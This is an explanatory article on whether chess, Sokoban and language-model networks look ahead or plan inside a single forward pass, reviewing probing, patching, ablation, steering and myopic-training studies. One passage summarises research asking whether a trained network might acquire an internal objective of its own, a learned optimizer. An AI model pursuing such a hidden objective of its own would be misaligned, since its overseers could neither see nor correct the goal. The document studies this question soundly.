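# Look-ahead and the Evaluation of Possible Futures Inside Neural Networks

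## Policy networks, external search and the tools for looking inside

Look-ahead means taking possible later steps into account when choosing the present one. A chess player might give up a knight because a rook can then deliver checkmate, and a poet might choose the middle of a line to suit the rhyme at its end. Chess programs have traditionally looked ahead by search, trying out moves and replies, scoring the positions they lead to and picking the move with the best prospects. Researchers have found that some neural networks that choose in a single calculation, without a separate search program, also hold information about later moves or words and use it in the present choice. The main cases are the chess network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), an open-source engine; networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares; and language models that settle on a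 rhyme before writing the line.

It is less clear whether this look-ahead follows one line of play a few moves deep or compares several futures and chooses among them by a score, which takes much more machinery. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about how these networks work and what researchers can measure inside them.

### One pass through a network

A policy network takes the current situation as input and outputs a probability for each possible next action. For a chess network, the situation is a position and the actions are moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the actions are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A chess network needs one forward pass per move, while a language model needs one per token. After each pass, the program running the language model picks a token using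 the probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

In a forward pass, a network processes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the parameters are set during training and then stay fixed. The Leela network at the centre of the chess research has 15 layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has 109 million parameters, while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives about 95 million.

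Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares of the board as a token. After every layer, each square has its own list of 768 numbers, called its activations. This makes the network unusually convenient to study, because researchers can examine a specific square after a specific layer, such as h4 after layer 10, and information about a move is usually found in the activations of the squares that the move involves.

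Attention passes information between squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight that sets how much the second square contributes to the update of the first. That makes 4,096 weights per head and about 1.5 million in the whole network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the transformer design that Leela now uses, gives an example. White has a rook on c1, and Black has a knight on c5 that is pinned, so moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it. One part of the attention calculation gives high weights to important pieces, another gives them to squares a rook's move away, and their sum makes the rook's square attend to the knight.

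In Leela, every square can draw on every other square. In a typical language model, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, but activations computed early in a sentence remain available to all later tokens.

At the end of the pass, an output module called the policy head scores each move using the final numbers for only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. It discards illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities.

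### Search from outside

In normal use, Leela searches before choosing a move instead of immediately playing the move its policy head ranks highest. It follows the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The network body that feeds the policy head also feeds a value head, which predicts how the game will end. Leela's value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. According to the Leela project's *Alphazero Primer*, the simplest way to combine these into one number is to subtract the probability of a loss from that of a win. A position with a 50% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing is then worth 0.3.

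A separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, calls this network over and over on positions that have not yet arisen. It keeps a tree of positions with the current one at the root, and for every move in the tree it stores the policy head's probability P, the number of visits N and the average value Q of the positions reached through that move. Each round starts at the root and repeatedly follows the move with the highest total of

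Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. There the network runs once. Its policy head supplies probabilities for the next moves, and the search passes the value back along the path into each average, reversing the sign at every step because what is good for one player is bad for the other. The factor c sets the balance between trusting the averages and trying neglected moves.

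Suppose, for example, that the search has made 100 visits and c is 2. A quiet move has P = 0.60, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, totalling about 0.25. A knight sacrifice has P = 0.05, 3 visits and an average of 0.05, totalling 0.30. The sacrifice gets the next visit, although the quiet move has a higher P from the policy head and a higher average. If that visit reaches a position worth 0.85, the sacrifice's average rises to 0.25 and its total to about 0.45, so it gets more visits. When the search budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

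AlphaZero ran 800 rounds of search per move during training. It lost none of its hundred match games against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, although it examined only 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute this to AlphaZero's neural network, which focuses the search on the most promising lines.

This external search generates candidate futures, scores them and uses the scores to choose. An ordinary program carries out each step, so anyone can check it. A single forward pass leaves no such record. The policy and value heads both take their input from the shared layers, and the policy head does not receive the value head's output. If the policy network compares futures by their value within one pass, it must therefore score them in the shared layers or in the policy head.

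### Training the two heads

The training data are games that the engine plays against itself with search switched on. For each position the search leaves behind a set of visit counts at the root. Training adjusts the policy head so that its probabilities match each move's share of those visits, and it adjusts the value head to predict the final result of the game. In the notation of Silver and colleagues the quantity to minimise is

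(z − v)² − π · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result (−1, 0 or +1), v the predicted value, π the visit shares and **p** the policy head's probabilities. The last term penalises large parameters, and its c is a different constant from the one in the search.

If the search spent 90% of its visits on a knight sacrifice, training moves the policy head towards giving that sacrifice a probability of 90% from the board position alone. A policy network has to produce in one pass what the search needed hundreds of network runs to find, which gives some reason to expect that it learns to anticipate. But the training target contains only the visit shares, not the lines the search examined, so a network can meet the objective just as well by recognising familiar patterns as by working out the continuation. The network in the look-ahead research did not generate its own games; Jenner and colleagues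 note that it learned from the searches of an earlier model.

The network still plays well without any search. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that used the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network and reached ratings above 2600. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network itself there, with some randomness in its opening moves, and measured ratings of roughly 2100 to 2300, depending on the time control. These ratings are all far above those of most amateurs and clearly below those of the best human players.

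### Reading information out

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to extract one piece of information. Jenner and colleagues trained probes to predict the destination square of the player's next move, after Leela's current move and the opponent's reply. The best probes were right on 92% of puzzles not used in training. The probes themselves might have learned to solve chess puzzles from a description of the board, so the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters, and accuracy fell to 15%. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the layout of the pieces alone probably gives some information about the answer, but most of the 92% depends on what Leela learned.

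A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Activations can carry a fact that has no influence on the output, or that merely correlates with something that does. Earlier work had decoded future words from a language model's activations, but Jenner and colleagues note that it did not focus on whether the model's prediction of the current word depended on this information about future words, and they distinguish their own study on this ground. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because a small classifier may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

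Researchers can also look at the middle of a forward pass with the logit lens, which applies the network's own output head to the activations after some layer and skips the contributions of all later layers. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to Leela's policy head. In one of their puzzles, where a knight sacrifice forces checkmate, the read-out favours queen moves before any attention has taken place, then captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The sacrifice ranks first only in the final output.

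The read-out gives the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. It does not show which considerations led to that move, or any future moves. The method also relies on intermediate activations being in a format that the output head can handle, so an odd result may reflect a mismatch. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by playing the read-outs from all layers against one another. Strength rose from 351 Elo at the input to 2268 at the output, so the read-outs do carry chess content, though the rating was still only about 1100 at layer 11. Some researchers train a small translator for each layer to remove the mismatch, but training it to reproduce the network's final answer tends to erase the disagreements between the middle layers and the output that the read-out could reveal.

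Both methods require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, but sparse features do not. A single activation usually helps represent many things, so researchers train a second network to rewrite the activations as a much longer list, mostly zeros. Each entry is a feature, which researchers interpret by collecting the inputs on which it is strongest. Monroe and colleagues did this for MAIA-3, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players, and obtained 8,192 features. Many match familiar tactics such as pins and forks (one piece attacking two others), and they are strongest on the squares involved. The work on rhyme planning in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar features.

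People label the features by inspecting examples, and a feature labeled "fork" may also respond to other things. The rewriting also loses some information. As with a probe, finding a feature for a future word or move does not show whether the output depends on it.

### Intervening in the calculation

To find out whether the network uses part of its internal computation, researchers change that part and observe the output. The chess studies usually report the effect as a change in a move's log odds. If a move has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Subtracting 1.88 from the log odds lowers the odds to e^−1.88, or about 0.15, and the probability to 0.15 / 1.15, or about 13%. The same subtraction always divides the odds by about 6.6, but the fall in percentage points depends on the move's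 starting probability.

| Starting probability | After a reduction of 0.5 | After 1.5 | After 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 67% | 58% |
| 50% | 38% | 18% | 13% |
| 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Published figures are often averages over thousands of positions, and a few positions with very large effects can raise such an average considerably.

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one detail. In a puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White wins by putting a knight on g6, where a pawn has to take it, and mating with a rook on h4. They made a second board by changing what is on h6 so that Leela no longer favours the knight move. They ran the original board through the network, but at one layer they replaced the activations of a single square with those from the altered board and let the remaining layers run. If patching h4 sharply lowers the log odds of the knight move, then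 h4 held information at that layer that the choice depends on. Repeating this for every square and layer maps where the important information is, and such maps are part of the evidence for look-ahead in Leela.

Patching can detect only information that differs between the two boards, but if they differ too much, patching nearly any activation affects the output. A crude change, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks the landing square, would mostly expose simple pattern recognition. Jenner and colleagues therefore chose changes that cut Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but barely altered the output of a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. Even then, a large effect from patching h4 does not show what the activations there represent. A probe is better for that, and the two methods work best when applied to the same squares.

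Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero. In one puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues zeroed a single attention weight out of the 1.5 million, and the probability of the right move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The drop is small in percentage points but amounts to 1.79 in log odds. Zeroing can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the output may then get worse for reasons unrelated to what the component normally does. For comparison, both chess studies also zeroed the other 4,095 weights of the same head all at once, to see whether the single weight mattered more. An ablation that has no effect doesn't show that the component is unused, since other components may supply the same information.

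Steering adds a pattern of numbers to a network's activations, or scales one already there, to shift what the network represents. Sandmann and colleagues computed the change at layer 13 that would make Leela's preferred moves do less to reduce the opponent's threats. Adding it raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Fifty random patterns, tested with the same procedure, produced substantially smaller gains, so the content of the pattern mattered and not just the disturbance. This shows that changing the activations in a certain direction changes the choice of move, but it is weaker evidence that the network relies on that direction without steering. Steering can also make the network fail puzzles it would otherwise solve. At the strength that worked best overall, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

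## What would count as look-ahead, planning or search inside a network

Researchers who find information about the future inside a network describe it as look-ahead, planning or search, and they do not agree on what these words mean. The findings are easier to compare when split into five claims about a network that is about to choose a move or a word:

1. Its activations represent a future, such as a later move or word.
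2. That representation affects the present choice.
3. The activations represent several candidate futures before the network commits to one.
4. The network scores these futures by how well they turn out.
5. The scores decide the choice.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for one does not establish the next. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), another study of language models, calls for both encoding evidence, which supports the first claim, and causal evidence, which supports the second.

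A network may represent only one future and still use it to make a choice. For example, a chess network could favour a knight sacrifice because it represents the rook move that follows, without representing what would follow any other first move. A network may also represent several futures without scoring them. A language model might represent two words that fit a rhyme and write the one with the stronger activation. If that strength only reflects how often each word appeared in similar training texts, the model has not evaluated the two options. A score has to depend on consequences, so changing how a future turns out should change its score.

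A network can choose the worse of two moves even when it is able to judge their outcomes correctly. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela favours the right move but the final output does not. Leela's value head nearly always gave a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy head chose. It evaluated the resulting positions in separate runs, so these results are not evidence that Leela scores both moves within one pass.

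### A choice between two moves

Suppose a knight is worth 3 points, a rook 5 and a queen 9, the usual values in chess. Move A captures a knight, but the opponent's reply captures a queen, so A ends at 3 − 9 = −6. Move B gives up a rook, but the player's next move captures a queen, so B ends at −5 + 9 = +4. Three quite different networks could all play B.

A pattern matcher plays the sacrifice B because such sacrifices worked in similar positions during training, and it represents no later moves. A network that follows one line represents the queen capture after B and plays B because of it, but does not represent how A ends. A network that compares lines stores −6 for A and +4 for B and plays the move with the higher value.

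Suppose researchers corrupt the activations that store the queen capture after B. The pattern matcher has no such activations, so nothing changes. B becomes less likely in the one-line network, because the stored capture was what favored the sacrifice. B also becomes less likely in the comparing network, where its stored outcome falls from +4 to −5, the plain loss of a rook. If each point of difference adds 0.5 to the log odds of the better move, B starts 10 points ahead of A, with log odds of 5 and a probability of 99%. After the corruption, B is only one point ahead, and its probability is 62%. Both networks would therefore show a large effect in a patching experiment, and researchers could not use it to tell them apart.

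Raising A's stored outcome from −6 to +6 does distinguish the three networks. In the comparing network, B is now two points behind A, so the probability of playing B falls to 27% and the network plays A. The other two networks store no outcome for A, so they still play B.

| Network | Original choice | Follow-up to B corrupted | Stored outcome of A raised to +6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | B | B, as before | Nothing to raise; plays B |
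| Follows B's line only | B | B becomes less likely | Nothing to raise; plays B |
| Compares both lines | B | B becomes less likely | Plays A |

The real experiment is harder, because researchers first have to find where the network stores A's outcome. If adding a pattern to the activations raises A's probability, the pattern might represent how A ends, or it might only mean "play A". Researchers can check by changing the line without directly editing the score. If they corrupt the opponent's queen capture after A, a network that computes its scores from the lines should raise A's outcome to +3. B would then lead by only one point, and its probability should again fall to 62%. A stored preference for A that did not come from the line would stay the same.

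### Where the published definitions stand

Jenner and colleagues say a network uses "look-ahead" when it represents future moves and relies on them to choose its present one. They list as a limitation that they tested only a single line of play and not whether Leela compares several, "what one might call *search*". By this standard, a network that considers a single line looks ahead, but it searches only if it compares several.

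Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning in language models by two conditions. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write a context that leads up to the word, which they call backward planning. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But a model can write "is" without representing the answer, so the backward condition is probably not met. A model would meet both conditions if its representation of "accountant" caused it to write "an" instead of "a" and then to write "accountant".

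Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, contrast planning with improvisation, in which a model writes one token at a time and settles on a rhyme only when it gets there. For a sparse feature to count as planning, it must promote a later token. They check this by passing the feature's direction through the model's output head and looking for that token near the top of the ranking. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the later token and remove the later token from the text. A feature that promotes the later token but matters only just before the model writes it counts as improvisation. They label a case "can't say" if the later token already appears in the prompt or if suppression produces nonsense.

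This test could miss some plans. A model might settle on its rhyme word early and still begin the line with "His", because most lines on the subject would begin that way. Suppressing the rhyme word would then leave the next token unchanged, so the case would not count as planning at that point. Nainani and colleagues do not present their definitions as complete, and one of their working assumptions is that planning for a later token always affects the tokens in between. The test is lenient in other respects, because a model can pass it by representing a single word, without representing alternatives or scoring them. The same is true of Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions.

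Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a different standard for their Sokoban network. They say a network plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is close to the meaning of planning in classical AI, searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and to one definition in neuroscience, choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Work on reinforcement learning usually also requires an explicit world model, a component that simulates what each action would do. Bush and colleagues accept any method of predicting consequences, since the networks they study lack such a component by definition. As evidence of evaluation, they look for signs that the network avoids or improves bad plans, and they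 mostly give examples in which a planned route changes after it turns out to be blocked or inefficient.

A network could meet the three conditions with one plan at a time. In the two-move example, it might compute that B ends at +4, play B if that score is above zero, and otherwise take the knight. Its choice depends on a score, although it never compares A with B. The five claims are therefore not strictly cumulative, because a network can score one future without representing several.

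The strictest definition comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* examines whether a trained network might acquire an objective of its own. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization; its designer did the optimizing. Likewise, the pattern matcher is not an optimizer, however well it plays. The comparing network is one if its scores come from an explicitly represented objective such as the material count.

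Under this definition, a network could be an optimizer without looking ahead, because the options need not be possible futures. For example, it could score every word in its vocabulary by how well it would rhyme at the current position in a line. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

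| Term | Needs a future that affects the choice | Needs several options | Needs scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead (Jenner and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Search (Jenner and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Implied by comparing lines |
| Latent planning (Hanna and Ameisen) | Yes, and it must shape the words before it | No | No |
| Planning (Nainani and colleagues) | Yes, and it must shape the words before it | No | No |
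| Planning (Bush and colleagues) | Yes | Not stated | Yes, by predicted consequences |
| Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, by an explicit objective |

The word "planning" causes the most confusion because researchers set different standards for it. If a language model represents one rhyme word early and shapes the line to reach it, Nainani and colleagues would say that it plans. Bush and colleagues would also want evidence that the model had evaluated that ending. Hubinger and colleagues' standard for an optimizer is stricter still. A Sokoban network that abandons blocked routes meets Bush and colleagues' standard, but to call it an optimizer, researchers would have to find an internal representation of its objective, such as having all the boxes on targets, and show that the network uses it to rank plans.

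### What a fixed number of layers allows

Comparing several lines of play takes more computation than following one, and a forward pass can do only a fixed amount. Leela's 15 layers run one after another, but each layer updates all 64 squares in parallel.

This rules out trying every sequence of moves. If every position offers about 35 legal moves, there are 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 sequences of three moves. Leela has 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations after each layer, so storing one number for each sequence would take up 87% of them and leave little room for the board. There are about 52.5 million sequences of five moves, more than a thousand times the number of activations. A network can store several pieces of information in one activation, but it is very unlikely to fit a thousand.

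A single forward pass cannot imitate Monte Carlo tree search, because each of the search's hundreds of rounds depends on the results of earlier ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that a model would struggle, within one pass, to run a search that chooses each step from intermediate results, continues for an unbounded number of steps and decides for itself when to stop. According to *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a wide network can evaluate independent branches in parallel across its attention heads, but its ability to return from a failed branch and try another depends on its number of layers. The claim about returning from failed branches rests partly on an assumption that deeper nesting needs more layers.

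A selective search takes much less computation. If it considers three candidate moves, with the best reply to each and one follow-up, it has three lines and nine moves to examine. With two replies to each candidate and two follow-ups to each reply, it has 12 lines. Leela has ample room for a dozen lines, and the network could work on them in parallel. It is harder to say how many moves deep each line can go, since later moves depend on earlier ones.

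On some problems, a network can search many steps ahead in a few layers. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on networks of points joined by one-way links. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next point on a path between them. The trained models stored the set of points reachable from each point, and each layer merged these sets. If the links run 1→2→3→4→5, one layer can combine neighbouring links to find that 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, and the next can combine these results to find that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer. This is parallel search, since the model explores from all points at once, although the only score it needs is whether a point's set contains the goal.

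Theoretical results show the same growth. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculate that the longest chain a sufficiently wide transformer with L attention layers can follow in one pass is between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps. The limit is 3 or 4 steps with 3 layers, and at least 16,383 with 15 layers. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead while searching a graph, or 4,097 steps with 15 layers. They add that a longer horizon does not by itself guarantee an efficient search.

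This doubling is possible in these problems because the input lists every link and following one link does not alter the others, so a network can work out two halves of a path separately and join them. Chess lacks both features, since a network receives only the current position and each move changes what later moves can do. In the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues described earlier, the rook mates on h4 only after a pawn has captured the knight on g6, so a network cannot establish that the rook move works without taking the earlier moves into account.

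Cellular automata are closer to chess in this respect. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at each step, following a fixed rule that sets each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) reports that predicting one, two, three and four steps ahead took at least 2, 4, 7 and 10 layers. If each further step took another three layers, a 15-layer network could predict five steps ahead but not six. This is only a rough guide to Leela, a much larger network trained on a different task, but it suggests that a few moves of look-ahead could use up most of the layers. A network that compares several lines would also need layers to score the final positions and pass the results back to the first move.

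Training also doesn't teach a network everything it could compute. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested this with a task in which several branches of equal length extend from a central point. Given the end of one branch, the model had to name that branch's first point, which it could work out only from the full path. They trained each model on a single branch length, with feedback only on whether the final answer was right, and counted any accuracy detectably above chance as success. Small transformers managed three steps of look-ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training on the task. The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, but it reached seven from examples in the prompt with its written reasoning switched off.

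Models trained on five-step problems could then solve problems of up to eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps had failed completely. The models could therefore carry out longer searches than they could discover in training. As Xu and colleagues point out, Saparov and colleagues' much smaller models solved problems of at least 15 steps because their training mixed short and long problems, which let the models extend a method that already worked. Chess games also mix one-move captures with longer combinations, which probably helps networks learn to look ahead. However, Saparov and colleagues found that learning got harder as the graphs grew, and that adding parameters did not help.

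All these limits apply to a single pass, and a language model runs a new pass for every token. The Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues carries its activations from one step to the next and runs three rounds of computation per step, so forcing it to stand still for five steps gives it 15 extra rounds. Leela's policy network, by contrast, starts again from the board at every move.

The limited depth may also affect whether training produces a search. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a penalty on computation time would favour heuristics worked out during training, and that the ability to save intermediate results would favour search. But they also guessed that a network trained to play chess well without an external search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Researchers can now test this guess on Leela's policy network, although measuring its playing strength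 is not enough.

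## When a future can be decoded but was not planned

The first of the five claims, that a network's activations represent a future, is the easiest to test in a language model because it takes only a probe for a later token. Such probes often succeed, but a later token can be decoded for reasons that have little to do with planning.

### Reading the token after next

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how far ahead they could predict a language model's output from its activations at a single token. They knew of no earlier work with that focus, and used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New", "York" and "City". The question is whether "York" can already be decoded from the activations at "in".

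Pal and colleagues first tried linear probes. They then tried transplants, running GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to hear more about something, and replacing the activations at its last token with the activations from the word "in" in the original prompt. If the model then writes "New York City", the transplanted activations contained enough information to produce the name. Generic prompts may not bring out everything the activations hold, so the third method used an artificial ten-token prompt for each layer, trained to make the model recover the later token as well as possible.

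The trained prompt worked best. On 1,000 test positions, it matched GPT-J's choice of the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table of the token that most often follows each token. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read from the last layer. Linear probes did worse. At layer 14 they were right 12% to 29% of the time, depending on the kind of token.

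Two design choices probably raised the 48% figure. Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. In the transplant tests they also fed the model the tokens in between, so it received "New" before it had to produce "York". Accuracy depended heavily on how predictable the text was. The method recovered the token after the next one 26% of the time where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time where that probability was above 90%.

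None of this requires planning. To predict "New", GPT-J has to retrieve the location of Madison Square Garden, which also provides the information needed to predict "York".

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names two explanations of why activations hold information that helps later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help the present prediction. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes only what the present prediction needs, and this happens to help later tokens too.

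Both are possible because of how training works. The training objective adds up a loss at every position, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Later tokens read earlier activations through attention, so the loss at the tenth token depends partly on what the model computed at the third. If θᵢ stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the gradient that training follows is

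Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

The terms with j = i improve the present prediction. Those with j > i change the computation at position i to improve later predictions, and they are the only source of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models without these terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training does not optimize them for later predictions. The myopia gap is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of an ordinary model.

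They first built a task that demands preparation. At each of 64 positions, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a bit. If the bit is 0, it has to output x, and if the bit is 1, it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. A model that waits until it needs the sum must compute ten sines at once in its second layer. Computing each sine when its number arrives and adding them up later is much easier, although the sine doesn't help with the output at that position.

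The ordinary models computed the sines in advance. After the first layer, a linear probe could read the sine of the current number but not those of earlier numbers, which appeared only after the second layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. With the bit set to 1 in 30% of positions, the ordinary model's loss was 0.0030 and the myopic model's was 1.03, little better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. Even with the bit set to 1 in only 1% of positions, so that about 90% of the sines were never used, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10.

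This is preparation, but the sines do not represent any future output. When the model stores a sine, it has no information about whether the bit will make it necessary. Pre-caching is therefore broader than planning, because a model can prepare material for later without having chosen what it will write.

The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens, using the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The last column of the table shows the probability a model would have to give the right token to get each loss.

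| Training | Source of earlier activations | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The model itself | 3.28 | 3.76% |
| Myopic | The model itself, with no reward for helping later tokens | 3.40 | 3.34% |
| Locally myopic | A frozen copy of the ordinary model | 3.26 | 3.84% |
| No context | None | 5.33 | 0.48% |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 1.93 of that, or 94%, from breadcrumbs alone. The locally myopic model reads activations prepared by the ordinary model but uses its own computation only to predict the next token. Its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model apparently loses very little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones. However, the passages were 64 tokens long, which limits how much preparation could help, and the myopic model fell further behind as the text went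 on.

The same GPT-2 architecture can show a large gap on a different task. On multiplication, it got 99% of products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number right with ordinary training and 26% with myopic training. Wu and colleagues also padded five-digit numbers with zeros to a length of ten. Predicting a padding zero takes no work, so the model can use that step to compute something for the answer. With padding, the ordinary model multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% without padding to 5% with it.

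The gap also grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, the largest tested. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, and that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger ones. The Pythia result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one because the dataset's 10 million passages were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so all the Pythia models started from ordinarily trained checkpoints. The gap may partly reflect how much a short period of myopic training disrupts a model that already prepares for later tokens, and this disruption may be greater in larger models.

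Researchers can also train a model with an extra objective of predicting several tokens ahead. *LightMTP* (2026) reports that this makes later tokens easier to read with a linear probe but, at the scale tested, eventually worsens next-token predictions. Ordinary training would therefore tend to keep information about later tokens only where it helps. Consistent with this, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that activations mostly encode the next few tokens, and encode tokens further ahead on tasks that require it.

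### Which features help later tokens

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a calculation learned because it helps at one position also runs at others, where it may help neither the current prediction nor later ones.

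They traced this in a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained it once, then repeated the run with the same data in the same order. In the repeat, they split every parameter update into its direct, pre-cached and shared parts and measured how far each part moved the network towards its final representation of the board. For squares that did not affect which moves were legal next, the direct part had no detectable effect, while the pre-cached and shared parts both had a positive one. The network still represented these squares, but less well. A probe can therefore find information that the network does represent but that serves no purpose in the present move.

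Repeating the training of a large model is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with over 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues worked from the finished network. They took 14,565 sparse features from layer 15 and found passages where each was strongest. At that token they set the feature to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the following tokens. Their measure is

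Q = (total change in the predictions after the next token) / (change in the next-token prediction)

A feature with a high Q mostly affects later predictions, and a feature with a low Q mostly affects the immediate prediction. Q ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features at both extremes were disproportionately about code and formal structure, and the feature with the highest Q was for class and method definitions.

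Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict later tokens from the activations, much like the probes in *Future Lens*, and checked how much the maps relied on each feature's direction. If pre-caching explained why later tokens are decodable, the maps should rely most on features with a high Q. But the correlation between reliance and Q was negative at every distance tested, up to five tokens ahead. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning.

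The finding supports breadcrumbs as an explanation of decodability, but it is weaker evidence about planning. If removing one feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and later ones by 0.1 in total, its Q is 0.5. If removing another changes the next prediction by 0.01 and later ones by 0.1 in total, its Q is 10. Both matter equally for later tokens, and their Q values differ only because their effects on the next token differ. A feature for "accountant" that makes a model write "an" instead of "a" has a large effect on the next token, so it could easily get a low Q and count as direct, although Hanna and Ameisen would call it planning. The linear maps also learn from general text, where easy continuations far outnumber the places where a model might plan a word.

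The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Wu and colleagues measure how much a model gains from preparing for later tokens, and Rofin and colleagues ask whether the prepared features are the ones a decoder reads. Model size does not explain the difference, since Gemma 2 2B is close in size to the largest Pythia model. A model can prepare a good deal, as the high-Q code features suggest, while a probe recovers later words mostly from features that help predict the next token.

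The small language models in the 2026 study gave stronger evidence of pre-caching than GPT-2 did. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, a much larger network. The comparison is rough because the data, the amount of training and the design all differ, but it shows that the myopia gap depends on more than the number of parameters. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about equally well on both kinds of model, so pre-caching apparently helps the models predict the stories well but isn't needed for simple syntax.

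### Properties of a whole response

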